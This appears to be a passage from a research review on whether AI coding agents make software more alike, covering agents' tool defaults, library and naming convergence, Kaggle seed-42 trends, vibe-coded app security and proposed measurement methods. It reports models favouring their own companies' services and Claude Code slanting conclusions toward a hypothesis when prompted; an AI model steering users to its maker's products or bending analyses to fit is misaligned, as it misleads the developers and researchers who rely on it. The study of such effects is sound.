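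The newer results also show how quickly a default can change. GitHub Actions and Stripe now accounted for every pick in their categories, but shadcn/ui fell from 90% to 52%. Fable 5 had replaced that one default with two, choosing shadcn/ui all 11 times in the Next.js project and a different collection, Mantine, all ten times in the browser app.

### A second company's agent

In March 2026, Amplifying compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.3. The questions covered 12 mostly different categories in five projects. According to *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), the agents had the same top pick in seven categories. Both chose custom code in six of those, and in the seventh they chose Grafana for collecting records of what a program does.

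When two agents both write custom code, they agree on not using a product, but their code could be nearly identical or quite different. The study didn't compare it. The agents' shared top picks were also often well short of a majority. For feature flags, for example, custom code made up 40% of Codex's picks and 41% of Claude Code's.

The agents differed most over JavaScript runtimes, the programs that run JavaScript outside a browser. Claude Code chose Bun in 63% of its responses and Node.js in 10%, while Codex chose Node.js in 50% and Bun in 13%. If two developers each got one of these answers at random, their choices would match 44% of the time if both used Claude Code, 32% if both used Codex, and 16% if they used different agents. Having two agents in use would add less variety in most other categories, because their choices differed less there.

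Using agents from more companies doesn't necessarily add much variety. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) compared two Chinese models with Claude Sonnet 5. The three models mostly made the same choices when asked in English, and Western tools made up about 96% of the Chinese models' picks. The answers changed when the same questions were asked in Chinese.

### Do models favour their own company's products?

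Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and OpenAI bought Statsig, a feature-flag service that Codex chose in 27% of its responses and Claude Code never chose. Ownership might explain these gaps, but Amplifying cautions that differences in training data or documentation could also produce them. Ownership is also a weaker explanation for the Bun gap because, according to Ong and Vikati, Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, four months before the purchase.

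Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested for favouritism more systematically. They wrote 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files or translating text, for which several large companies offer comparable services. Ten of their models had ties to one of those companies: Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, or Microsoft and OpenAI, which the researchers treated as one. Three others, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no such ties and served as controls. The score for each model was

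favouritism = share of its choices that go to its own company − share of the controls' choices that go to that company

If a Google model chose Google's services 50% of the time and the controls did so 30% of the time, its score would be 20 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' rate accounts for services that are popular with every model.

When the models wrote single pieces of code, six of the ten clearly favoured the company that made them, by up to 18.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect was generally stronger when they worked as agents building ten-file projects. All seven models tested this way had positive scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 39.2 points. Listing the alternatives in the request did not reliably reduce the effect.

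Early choices also tended to persist. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file of 76% of its projects. In those projects, it chose Google 90% of the time in four later files that did unrelated jobs. When Catal and colleagues supplied a first file that used a particular company's service, three models they tested mostly stayed with that company, especially if it was the model's own developer.

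Catal and colleagues point out that their results show what the models choose, not why. The controls can't fully correct for differences in popularity, documentation or how well a service suits the task. Some models also go against the pattern. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, most often recommended Claude when Ong and Vikati asked in English which AI model an app should call.

Favouritism makes the work of people who use the same model more alike, but it can preserve differences between work done with different companies' models. In one of Catal and colleagues' examples, Amazon's Nova Pro used Amazon's messaging service, while the other models shown used Google's. This made that set of programs more varied, but if most developers used Nova Pro, the same preference would make the field less varied.

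An agent's defaults can also come from the product it belongs to. Amplifying found that OpenAI's Dots, an agent that builds apps, puts them on OpenAI's own platform by default. OpenAI may have designed the product that way.

### Small tasks and new projects

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 525 short Python tasks. The instructions said to use an external library but didn't name one. Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries across all the tasks.

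Twist and colleagues consider this range narrow because more than 7,000 Python libraries have over 100,000 downloads. But the reference solutions to the same 525 tasks used only 34 libraries. By that standard, the models' range was about as wide as the tasks required.

There is better evidence that the models overused particular libraries. Eight models answered each task three times. For 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use NumPy, a library for numerical work, at least one of the 24 responses did. No single model used NumPy unnecessarily in more than 45% of tasks.

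The models were more repetitive when they started whole projects. Twist and colleagues asked each of the eight models 100 times for the initial code of a database project, and every model used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of its responses. For a deep-learning project, the usual library depended on the model. GPT-4o mini used TensorFlow in 97% of its responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch in all of them, and Mistral 7B used Keras in all of them.

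Twist and colleagues also gave the models five projects for which Python is usually a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. The models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety. This fits the middle-of-the-road reading better than the neglect of Redux does, because Python is one of the most popular languages. The models' rankings of the best languages and libraries for these projects poorly predicted which ones they then used.

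### What agents import in real projects

In real projects, agents use a much longer list of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five coding agents and found that they imported 3,988 different packages. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents use the same few libraries wherever they work.

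The long list is weaker evidence of what agents would choose on their own, because only 1.3% of the pull requests added a dependency that the project didn't already list. The pull requests also came from 1,832 projects, so the total is about two packages per project.

Some packages were also far more common than others. Among the JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests that imported an external package, 36% imported React, which builds user interfaces. Among the Python ones, 42% imported pytest, a testing tool. These shares might be just as high in developers' own pull requests, but the study did not compare the two.

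The 345 pull requests that added dependencies added 2,128 in total, 1,119 of them distinct. Much of this variety came from a few pull requests that set up entire new projects. Agents may therefore choose most of their tools in a short period at the start of a project, and those choices can shape later work, as the first file did in Catal and colleagues' tests. The sample is limited to projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, so it probably includes few projects at their start and is unlikely to cover, for example, a booking app that someone vibe-codes for a hair salon.

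### Twenty analyses of the same question

Agents also choose methods. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents and people analysed whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question with many defensible approaches. In an earlier project, 73 research teams had independently analysed the same survey data. The study compared 20 of those teams, chosen at random, with 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex on the same task.

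Each run or team could try several specifications, which are versions of the analysis, each with a particular outcome, set of countries and statistical method. The human teams averaged 15.9 specifications, Codex 17.9 and Claude Code 52.9. For both people and agents, most estimates were too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' variety of method and that Claude Code exceeded it.

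But the number of specifications measures effort within a run. If 20 agent runs all try the same 50 specifications, their 1,000 results come from only 50 different analyses, whereas 20 human teams that each try 16 specifications nobody else tries produce 320 different analyses. Someone who reads only one report therefore gets more from an agent, even though the human teams are more useful to a field that depends on independent teams trying different things.

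Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the specifications themselves, using 174 yes-or-no choices:

similarity = number of choices both specifications make / number of choices either makes

Codex matched the human teams in the number of specifications, but its specifications were much more alike. The median similarity between two specifications was 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for the teams.

Claude Code's median was also about 0.45, but its runs could still have differed less from one another than the teams did. Suppose ten runs each try the analysis both with and without a control for unemployment, while five of ten human teams include the control and five leave it out. Two specifications from different runs would agree about the control half the time, and two from different teams would agree almost as often, even though all ten runs did the same thing and the teams were split.

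A better guide to the differences between runs is the share of runs or teams that used a method at least once:

| Method | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 13 countries as an earlier study | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Eastern Europe included | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All available countries | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Change in immigration as a measure | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Attitudes to housing as an outcome | 75% | 100% | about 85% |

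Two runs are most likely to differ on a method that half of all runs use, and they can't differ on one that all or none use. In their text, Alizadeh and colleagues give figures for all three groups on 11 choices, including these five. From those figures, two human teams would differ on about 28% of the choices, two Codex runs on 20% and two Claude Code runs on 17%. The comparison is rough because it covers only 11 of the 174 choices. The Claude Code runs also look alike partly because they had more specifications, which made each run more likely to try each method at least once. Even so, the comparison suggests that these extra specifications did not make Claude Code's runs differ from one another more than the human teams did.

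The agents' written plans were also more uniform in some respects. For example, every plan from both agents included a comparison of different sources of immigration data, and no human plan did. This comparison may well be good practice, but if researchers generally left the plan to an agent, it would be one more thing that every analysis had in common.

Real researchers would give their agents different instructions, which might restore some variety, but could reduce it if many of them asked for the same thing. Under the neutral prompt, two of Claude Code's 20 runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy. When the prompt told it to select the results that best fitted that hypothesis, 18 runs reached that conclusion, although the estimates hardly changed. The number of Codex runs that reached it rose only from three to five.

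### What developers would have chosen

The many-analysts study has a human comparison, but the studies of tool choice don't. Ong and Vikati say that theirs is not a survey of developers. Without a human comparison, even a share as high as Stripe's is hard to interpret. The agent changed almost nothing if nine in ten developers would have picked Stripe for the same two projects, but it removed a lot of variety if only half would have. GitHub Actions is probably closer to the first case, since one response recommended it partly because the project was already on GitHub, and many developers would reason the same way.

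Market share can't replace this comparison, because it includes projects started years ago. Redux may have a large share mainly because many older apps use it. Developers starting a new app in 2026 may also prefer Zustand, which would make Claude Code's choice ordinary. The same applies to Drizzle and Prisma. The choice of Zustand over Redux is therefore good evidence that the models don't simply copy the existing mix of tools, but weaker evidence that their choices are unusual for new projects.

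To fill the gap, researchers could give Ong and Vikati's starter projects and questions to several hundred developers who work without AI. They would need to compare developers with agents separately for each project, using one choice per developer and one response per agent run, because pooling the projects could hide agreement within them. Developers who look for advice online may also converge on what the most popular tutorials recommend.

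Ong and Vikati left the choice of tool open in every prompt, so their percentages describe only requests where the agent can choose. It would help to know how often developers make such requests, since some will name a tool themselves and others may have to follow company rules about which services they can use.

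## Is finished software becoming more alike?

Names and routine code in finished programs are becoming more alike, but it is less clear whether methods are. The best evidence on both comes from programming contests, where methods seem to have stayed about as varied as before. No good study yet compares the simple websites and apps that people now vibe-code with similar ones made without AI.

### The number 42

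The website Kaggle hosts machine-learning contests in which people compete to make the most accurate predictions from the same data. Burtch studied 61,565 Python programs that 28,926 people published there for 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest has the same task, so changes in the programs' similarity are less likely to come from changes in what people are making.

Such programs make many random choices, such as which rows of data to hold back for checking. A programmer can set a seed, a number that fixes these choices so the program gives the same result each time. Almost any whole number will do. Many programmers use 42, the answer to the ultimate question of life in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

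When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of the programs that set a random seed used the number 42. By May 2026, 91.9% did. In a separate sample of machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, the share also rose faster after ChatGPT's release, and it passed 70% in early 2026.

To find out how much the trend changed, Burtch used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the data before an event and another to the data after it:

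y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Post + β₃(t × Post) + error

Here y is the share of programs using 42, and t is the number of months since ChatGPT's release, negative for months before it. Post is 0 before the release and 1 after it. β₀ is the level the pre-release trend had reached at the release, β₁ is the monthly rise before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the monthly rise afterward.

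For seed 42, the four estimates are 42.4, 0.315, 0.165 and 0.918 percentage points. Twenty months after the release, the fitted share is about 67%, compared with 49% if the earlier trend had continued. There was no clear jump at the release, which makes sense if people took up AI gradually.

Burtch's text gives the later monthly rise as 0.92 points, but that is only the increase over the earlier rate of 0.315 points a month. The full rise is 0.315 + 0.918, or 1.23 points a month, about four times the earlier rate. The higher figure also fits the data better. Over 41 months, it would take the share to about 93%, while 0.92 points a month would take it only to 80%.

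This method can't show that AI caused the change, because anything else that changed programmers' habits from late 2022 would have the same effect. Burtch therefore looked for signs of AI in the programs' comments, the notes that explain what the code does. He trained a classifier on comments written before ChatGPT and comments written by four AI models. After he adjusted for differences between contestants and between contests, programs with the highest possible AI score were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than those with the lowest.

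That supports a link with AI, but it leaves much of the rise unexplained. By mid-2026, the classifier flagged only about 17% of programs, but it must miss many people who used AI and then deleted or rewrote the comments. Others may have copied 42 from other contestants' published programs.

### Similar wording, varied methods

A seed is a single number, so Burtch also compared whole programs. He used the two measures described earlier, TF-IDF for wording and Voyage embeddings for method. In his test with 25 invented programs, they had separated names from methods perfectly. He removed the comments and hid the seeds so that the spread of 42 could not affect the results. He kept only each person's last program before a contest's deadline, so that prolific contestants would not count more than once.

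The table shows how the monthly trends changed after ChatGPT's release. Negative numbers mean that programs in the same contest became more alike relative to the earlier trend.

| Measure | Level at release | Change in monthly trend | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance in wording | 0.777 | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Average distance in method | 0.556 | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to 0.0006 |
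| Effective rank of wording | 33.5 | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
| Effective rank of method | 25.2 | +0.044 | −0.019 to 0.106 |

The fall in wording distance adds up to about 0.07 over 42 months, or 9% of the level at release. The effective rank of wording fell by about 20% over the same period. Neither measure of method changed significantly.

Most of the convergence in wording came from routine parts of the programs, such as variable names and the commands that load data or draw charts. The commands that call a machine-learning algorithm did not clearly converge. Burtch explains this with the delegation hypothesis, in which a contestant may ask for a particular algorithm but not care what the AI calls the table of data. This is plausible, but he did not see anyone's prompts.

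Wording and method also can't always be separated. The names of imported libraries converged about as fast as the names of variables. Two people who import the same library may only be loading their data in the same way, or they may be using the same kind of model.

Beginners who rely on AI could have joined and made the average program more conventional, even if nobody else changed how they worked. Burtch therefore repeated the analysis with people who had published at least one program before ChatGPT, comparing each person's later work with their earlier work. By the first half of 2026, their programs were 0.032 closer in wording to others in the same contest, but no closer in method.

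This makes it unlikely that newcomers explain all of the increase in similarity. But the comparison seems to include newcomers among the "others". If so, a veteran who had always written conventional code could end up closer to the rest without changing how they write it.

### Have the methods really stayed varied?

Burtch concludes that AI is standardising how contestants express their solutions, not how they solve problems. The average distances are weak evidence that their methods are not becoming more alike, because the interval for method runs from −0.0021 to 0.0006 and so includes a fall as large as the one in wording.

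The two scales differ, so equal numbers don't mean equal losses, but the problem remains if we use percentages. A change of −0.0021 a month would add up to a loss of 16% of the method distance at release, compared with the estimated 9% loss for wording. The data are therefore compatible with either considerable narrowing of methods or none.

A second embedding model, Cohere Embed v4, gives an interval of −0.0011 to 0.0018. This allows for a smaller fall than the first model's interval does and excludes a fall of 0.0017, though the second model's scale may differ too.

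Effective rank is better evidence that methods stayed varied. Even at the lower end of its interval, the loss over 42 months would be about 3%, far less than the 20% for wording. However, effective rank doesn't measure how far apart the programs are, so methods could differ in as many ways as before but by smaller amounts.

One of Burtch's tests shows some convergence in method. In contests where the share of programs with AI-style comments was ten percentage points higher, the average distance was 0.017 lower for wording and 0.009 lower for method. The result for method was statistically significant (p = 0.028), even after he adjusted for similarity in wording. Contests with more AI use may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that AI narrowed the methods. But it is some evidence, so his statement that he found "no evidence" of such narrowing is too strong. Methods have probably converged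 less than wording, if they have converged at all.

### Names in new projects

Contest programs are a small part of all software. In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) compared a much wider range of projects on GitHub, though only by how programmers name things. They described each project with 27 figures, such as the average length of its function names and the share written in snake_case (`load_data`) or camelCase (`loadData`). They then computed the average distance between projects started in the same three months.

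Among more than 225,000 Python projects, this distance was fairly stable for years, then fell by 19.7% between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It also fell towards the end of the period in the other five languages studied, but at different times. In TypeScript, for example, names had grown more varied before they began to converge.

Projects whose saved changes mentioned an AI tool used longer names and followed their language's usual naming style more closely. In Python, 80% of their function names were in snake_case, compared with 73% in other projects. In Java, 86% were in camelCase, compared with 78%. AI may therefore be strengthening each language's existing convention instead of spreading one style across all languages.

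Tamura and Tsugawa don't claim that AI caused the convergence. A project that mentions Claude may be an app that uses Claude rather than one Claude helped to write. They also collected the code after the projects began, often years later, so older projects had more time to change. Local habits also survived, since in five of the six languages, projects were more alike if their owners were close in a network of people who had worked on the same code.

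*code_transformed* (2025) found a similar shift in 22,074 projects linked to research papers. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in late 2025. Xu, Huang and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think AI probably sped up trends, some of which had already begun.

But a style can spread without making names more alike. If we divide names into just snake_case and everything else, the chance that two random names are of the same kind fell from about 52% at the start to 50% at the end. The spread of snake_case would reduce variety only once it was clearly the majority style, so Tamura and Tsugawa's distances are better evidence of convergence than the rise of any one style.

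There is also evidence that AI encourages programmers to try new things. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to estimate the share of American developers' Python code on GitHub that AI had written, and compared the same developers at different levels of AI use. Writing 30% of their code with AI was associated with using 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. Daniotti and colleagues say this contradicts the idea that AI helps individuals at the expense of collective innovation.

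A thousand developers can each try a library that is new to them and all choose the same one, so this kind of experimentation doesn't quite show that software is becoming more varied. The study also counted library combinations that nobody had used before, which is better evidence of exploration. But the number of novel works can rise while most of the others grow more alike, as with the AI-assisted pictures discussed earlier. The data also end in December 2024, before coding agents were as capable and widely used as they are now.

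### Fifty long-lived projects

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) seems at first to offer the clearest evidence against convergence. Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues chose 25 Java and 25 Python projects that were at least five years old and showed signs of coding-agent use. They compared each project's code from 2021 with the functions (named blocks of code that do one job) that developers added by 2024, and with those added between 2024 and 2026.

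In Java, similarity was significantly lower in both later periods than in 2021. On a measure of wording and structure, it was typically 0.044 lower by 2024 and 0.040 lower by 2026. Similarity of meaning also fell significantly when measured with one embedding model, but not with another. In Python, similarity did not change significantly. Marchezan and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted development does not necessarily make code more alike.

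However, they compared functions only within the same project, which they acknowledge doesn't measure convergence between projects. In one highly similar pair, from the text-labelling tool doccano, one function deleted labels and the other deleted comments. If an agent replaced both with one shared function, doccano would become less repetitive, but that wouldn't show whether it had become more like other projects.

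Similarity within and between projects can even move in opposite directions. Suppose two hotels each have a booking system with separate, nearly identical functions for cancelling a room, a table and a spa visit, but these functions differ considerably between the two hotels. Both hotels then ask the same agent to tidy up their code, and it replaces each set with the same single function for cancelling any booking. Similarity falls within each system but rises between them.

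Sample size may also explain some of the fall in Java. The researchers looked for each function's 20 closest matches. The 2021 pool had about 20,000 functions per project because it included all the code written up to then, while the later pools had only about 2,000 new functions per project. A larger pool is more likely to contain close matches, which makes the 2021 code look more repetitive.

Comparing the two later periods is fairer because their pools were nearly equal in size. Similarity in Java hardly changed between those periods. Python functions tended to be more alike in wording and structure in 2026 than in 2024, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The study is therefore not good evidence that AI makes code more varied, even within a project.

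### The apps that people make from scratch

Contests and old projects are quite different from the bakery website or booking form that somebody vibe-codes in an afternoon. Contestants have a reason to look for an unusual method, because one that everybody uses is unlikely to win. In an old project, the existing code determines many choices, and agents tend to follow it. The owner of a new booking form mostly wants it to work. Burtch expects methods to converge more in routine work, where people have less reason to be different.

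For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 apps that come closer to this kind of work. AI had written at least 90% of the code in each, and the typical app's first and last saved changes were about eight days apart. About 96% were web apps, and the most common tools included React, Vite, Tailwind CSS and shadcn/ui.

The shared tools suggest that the apps may be alike, but the study was about security and did not measure how similar the apps were. It also covered only apps made with Claude Code or Lovable, so the list of tools partly reflects those two products' defaults. Many people who build web apps without AI also use React, so a comparison with their apps would have to look beyond the tools, for example at how the apps store data or handle a cancelled booking.

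A little evidence comes from students, who also often just need a program that works. In *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026), over 80% of students reused AI code with little or no change, and the researchers judged the final programs highly similar. But the students had all started from the same partly written program, which would have made their work alike anyway. The researchers also took the lack of clearly separated clusters among the programs as a sign of similarity, although very varied programs can fail to form clear clusters too.

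### Useful conventions and shared mistakes

Some of this convergence is welcome. A programmer who takes over someone else's project will understand it more easily if the functions are called `load_data` and `train_model` rather than `ld2` and `go`. Tamura and Tsugawa make the same point about collaboration. In the projects Marchezan and colleagues studied, the number of code smells (signs that code may be hard to maintain) per function was about 7% lower in 2026 than in 2021. Better habits or more tidying up might explain the drop as well as AI does.

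A convention that is harmless when one person follows it can cause problems when everybody does. If contestants use the same standard command to hold back a fifth of the data for checking, and all use random seed 42, they will all hold back the same rows. If those rows happen to be unusually easy to predict, every contestant will overestimate their model's accuracy in the same way, whereas with different seeds only a few would.

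Shared mistakes matter more when they affect security. Deng and colleagues examined 200 of the apps live on the web and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. In 64%, some users could reach data or functions that should have been closed to them. One app let people log in without checking their password, because the AI had left a note to add the check later and nobody added it. The researchers traced the vulnerabilities to eight recurring kinds of failure, such as protecting new parts of an app but not the old ones.

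The figures don't show that AI makes apps less secure, because there was no matching group of apps written by people, who also forget to check passwords. But *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that the same flaws recur in unrelated apps written by the same model, and that different models tend to produce different flaws. Someone who learns which flaws a model tends to produce may therefore know where to look for weaknesses in many of the apps it wrote.

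Such flaws can also be harder to repair than those in a shared library. When thousands of apps use one login library, its maintainers can fix a mistake once and publish an update. But agents now often write similar login code separately for each app, so each owner has to find and fix the same mistake.

Burtch also tested whether similar programs fail together. During a Kaggle contest, a public leaderboard ranks entries on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on another part that stays hidden. Entries that fit the public part too closely do worse on the hidden part. Across 129 contests, Burtch compared the similarity of the published programs with the average drop in score from the public part to the hidden part. He measured the drop only for teams that had published no code, so that no program counted in both measures.

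Contests with more similar programs had larger drops on average. The typical contest with similar programs did no worse than the typical one with varied programs, but severe drops were about twice as common in the most uniform contests. We would expect this if similar programs share their mistakes, because they would then tend to fail together.

An older result seems to point the other way. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proved that similarity between models can limit overfitting to reused test data. One of a hundred very different models is more likely to do well on the test by luck than one of a hundred near-copies. Among 66 well-known image classifiers, pairs were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

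The two results are compatible. Mania and colleagues studied the largest gap between test score and true accuracy for any model in a group, while Burtch studied the drop for a whole group. When models are similar, it can be less likely that at least one gets a misleading score, but more likely that all of them do.

Burtch's result is still only a correlation. A lack of public data, for example, might both push people towards the same few methods and make a contest's public scores unreliable. He adjusted for each contest's size, prize, year and subject, but some such differences are hard to measure. The result is also only limited evidence about AI, because changes over time account for just 7% of the variation in how similar contests' programs are in wording, and 3% of the variation in how similar they are in method. Most of the rest comes from differences between the contests' tasks, which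 would exist without AI.

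## How could convergence be tracked across projects and users?

Most studies of finished work can't show who made each choice. Boussioux and colleagues don't know which students asked for their typefaces, and Burtch never saw the Kaggle contestants' prompts. A study could record each decision and whether the person or the AI made it, then compare how much the two sets of choices vary. A full study would also need people who work without AI, and they are becoming hard to find. But teams, researchers and AI companies could each run a smaller version now.

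### One row for each decision

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming tool that already works this way. Aporia asks a programmer yes-or-no questions about a planned feature and keeps the answers in a list the programmer can edit. In the paper's example, Nikos is building a website for reviewing conference papers. An ordinary agent writes a long plan that includes hiding reviewers' names from authors. Nikos accepts it without noticing that he could also have hidden authors' names from reviewers.

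A study could keep similar records for many projects. These invented rows are for a bakery's website:

| Question | Choice | Who settled it at first | Alternative considered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | Blue | AI (beige) | Yes, by the user |
| Taking orders | By telephone | User | Yes, by the user |
| Database | PostgreSQL | Existing code | No |
| Heading typeface | Playfair Display | AI | No |

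The third column needs "existing code" as an answer because agents nearly always follow a pattern that a project already uses, as Zhu and colleagues found. A study that counted these choices as delegated would credit the agent with decisions that someone may have made years earlier.

That column should also describe the first request, even if the user later changes the result. If the researchers moved the background colour to "user" once the baker had replaced beige with blue, only the defaults that users kept would remain under "AI", and those choices would look alike however many people had changed theirs.

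The last column helps separate defaults that people accept without thinking from those they prefer. Sometimes the evidence is public. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) includes a close reading of 20 pull requests, which found that developers often gave Copilot the same task several times to explore different solutions. Most people leave no public record like this, so researchers would have to ask them soon afterwards.

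Rios-Sialer argues that the people affected should say which differences matter and how to measure them. A baker, for example, may care about the photographs but not at all about the database. Researchers should settle the questions, and what counts as a different answer, before they see any results.

### The effect of delegation

For each question, the researchers would compute the effective number of choices across projects, using equally large samples. Suppose these are the averages:

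| Kind of choice | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | 6.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |
| Specified | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

The estimate is then

effect of delegation = change on delegated choices − change on specified choices

which is −4.0 − (−0.5) = −3.5. The subtraction removes anything that affects both kinds of choice equally, such as a general fashion for simpler websites.

The top left figure is a baseline from people who work without AI and so don't delegate anything to it. If researchers assigned the choices at random, as in the bakery test proposed earlier, some AI users would delegate each decision and others would specify it. The group without AI would provide the same baseline for both, so both rows start at 6.0.

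Without random assignment, researchers would have to compare decisions that users usually leave to the AI, such as the typeface, with ones they usually specify, such as the opening hours. The two kinds of decision would differ in how much they varied to begin with, and could also differ in how that variety changed over time. For example, if one payment company drove out its rivals, projects would vary less in which payment company they used, a choice many people delegate, even if AI had nothing to do with it. Researchers should check whether variety in the two kinds of decision followed similar trends before people began using AI.

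They should also report the proportion of variety that remains. A fall from 20 typefaces to 15 is larger in absolute terms than a fall from 4 payment services to 1, but it leaves 75% of the variety rather than 25%. In the table above, 33% of the variety remains in delegated choices and 92% in specified ones.

The difference can also hide a loss of variety. If AI made specified choices much more alike too, their figure might fall to 3.0. The estimated effect of delegation would then shrink to −1.0, even though the websites as a whole would be more alike than before. A study should therefore publish all four figures.

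### Choosing what to compare

If everyone works from the same brief, differences in what people are making can't explain the result. But the wording of the brief matters. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues in which changing only a prompt's wording produced programs with different structures. Giving everyone the same prompt shows how much the AI's choices vary on their own. Real users write their own prompts, so a second group should get the facts about the bakery and write the request in their own words.

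Following the same people before and after they take up AI rules out the arrival of beginners as an explanation for convergence. It doesn't rule out fashion, so the study should also follow people who haven't taken up AI, over the same months. Researchers should follow people rather than projects, because many projects have used AI from the start. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, examined 100 projects set up for GitHub Copilot. Some added the set-up file only after years, but many had it within six days of starting, so they have no earlier period to compare with.

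Comparing several models across several platforms can show where a default comes from. If the same model chooses different layouts on two website builders, the builders' templates or instructions are probably responsible. A platform's less visible features can also matter. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), agents looked at over 11% more of a project's files when the same kind of search tool accepted more natural language. Ideally, a study would test every model on every platform, which is expensive but possible with two or three of each.

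The records should also name the model behind each decision, since many projects use more than one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 41% of surveyed developers used different models for different stages of the work, such as planning and writing code, and that only 27% usually kept the tool's default model.

### Seventy-three websites and 2,628 pairs

The 73 student websites form 73 × 72 / 2 = 2,628 pairs, but these aren't 2,628 independent pieces of evidence, because each site belongs to 72 pairs. If one student had chosen a bright orange page instead of a white one, the scores for all 72 of that site's pairs could have changed.

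Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give the example of a new government that changes a country's relations with every other country at once. They simulated data with between 20 and 150 members. Methods that ignored the fact that pairs share members greatly understated the uncertainty, while their corrected method was reliable once there were about 50 to 100 members.

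The size of the error is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the distance between two sites is

distance = overall average + a(i) + a(j) + e(i, j)

where a(i) is how unusual site i is and e(i, j) is peculiar to the pair, and each of these terms has a variance of 1. The variance of the average distance across 73 sites is then 4/73 + 1/2,628, or about 0.055. Treating the pairs as independent gives 3/2,628, or about 0.0011. The square root of the ratio is about 7, so the study's margin of error would be seven times too small.

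One remedy is to resample whole websites. The researcher draws 73 sites at random from the original 73, allowing repeats, and computes the average distance between them. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the average depends on which sites happened to be in the sample. The calculation should skip pairs of copies of the same site, because their distance of zero would make the sites look more similar than they are.

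If some people made several websites, the researcher should sample by person and keep each person's sites together. Decisions from the same project should also be kept together, because they may not be independent. For example, an agent that picks a particular web framework may then pick the hosting service that usually goes with it.

### Who used AI?

Some agents sign their commits (saved changes to a project's code), and others leave instruction files or labelled pull requests. Any one of these traces misses a lot of agent activity. Khosravani and Mockus searched for agents in an archive of more than 180 million code repositories. By October 2025, they could link 850,157 commits to Claude Code, but its official account was listed as the author of only 28,154 of them (3.3%).

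The sign a study uses to identify agents also affects which agents it finds. Another collection contained 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and only 5,137 from Claude Code, but the archive contained only 843 recognisable Codex commits. A study that relied on pull requests would mostly describe Codex's defaults, while one that relied on commits would barely include them.

In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) report that the commits show no trace of an agent in over 40% of projects that have other signs of one. They also note that the original prompt is usually missing, so the finished code rarely shows whether the user specified a given choice.

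Software that guesses from a commit's contents whether an agent made it doesn't solve the problem. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the signatures from commits in 1,226 repositories and tested several detectors. Known agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the main test, or 59 in every 1,000. Out of 1,000 commits, the most precise detector would flag about 88, of which only 29 would be by known agents. Some of the rest may also be AI work, because the "human" label meant only that a commit had no recognised sign of AI.

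Detectors can also make AI work look more alike than it is. If a detector recognises AI websites by their cream backgrounds, nearly all the sites it finds will have cream backgrounds. A detector should not rely on the features a study compares. The detectors in *Agent or Human?* relied mostly on the size of a change and the length of the message describing it, which makes them safer for a study of database choices than for one of how people describe their work.

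### Finding people who don't use AI

*Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found that coding agents were already ubiquitous in its sample of new GitHub projects. Many projects that appear to be written only by people may therefore contain undetected AI work.

A little hidden AI use only slightly shrinks the measured gap between people who use AI and people who don't. Suppose two people working without AI make the same choice 20% of the time, two AI users do so 70% of the time, and a mixed pair does so 20% of the time. The true gap between the groups is 50 percentage points. If 30% of the group recorded as working without AI secretly used it, that group's rate would rise from 20% to 24.5%, and the gap would shrink to 45.5 points. If half of them did, the gap would be 37.5 points.

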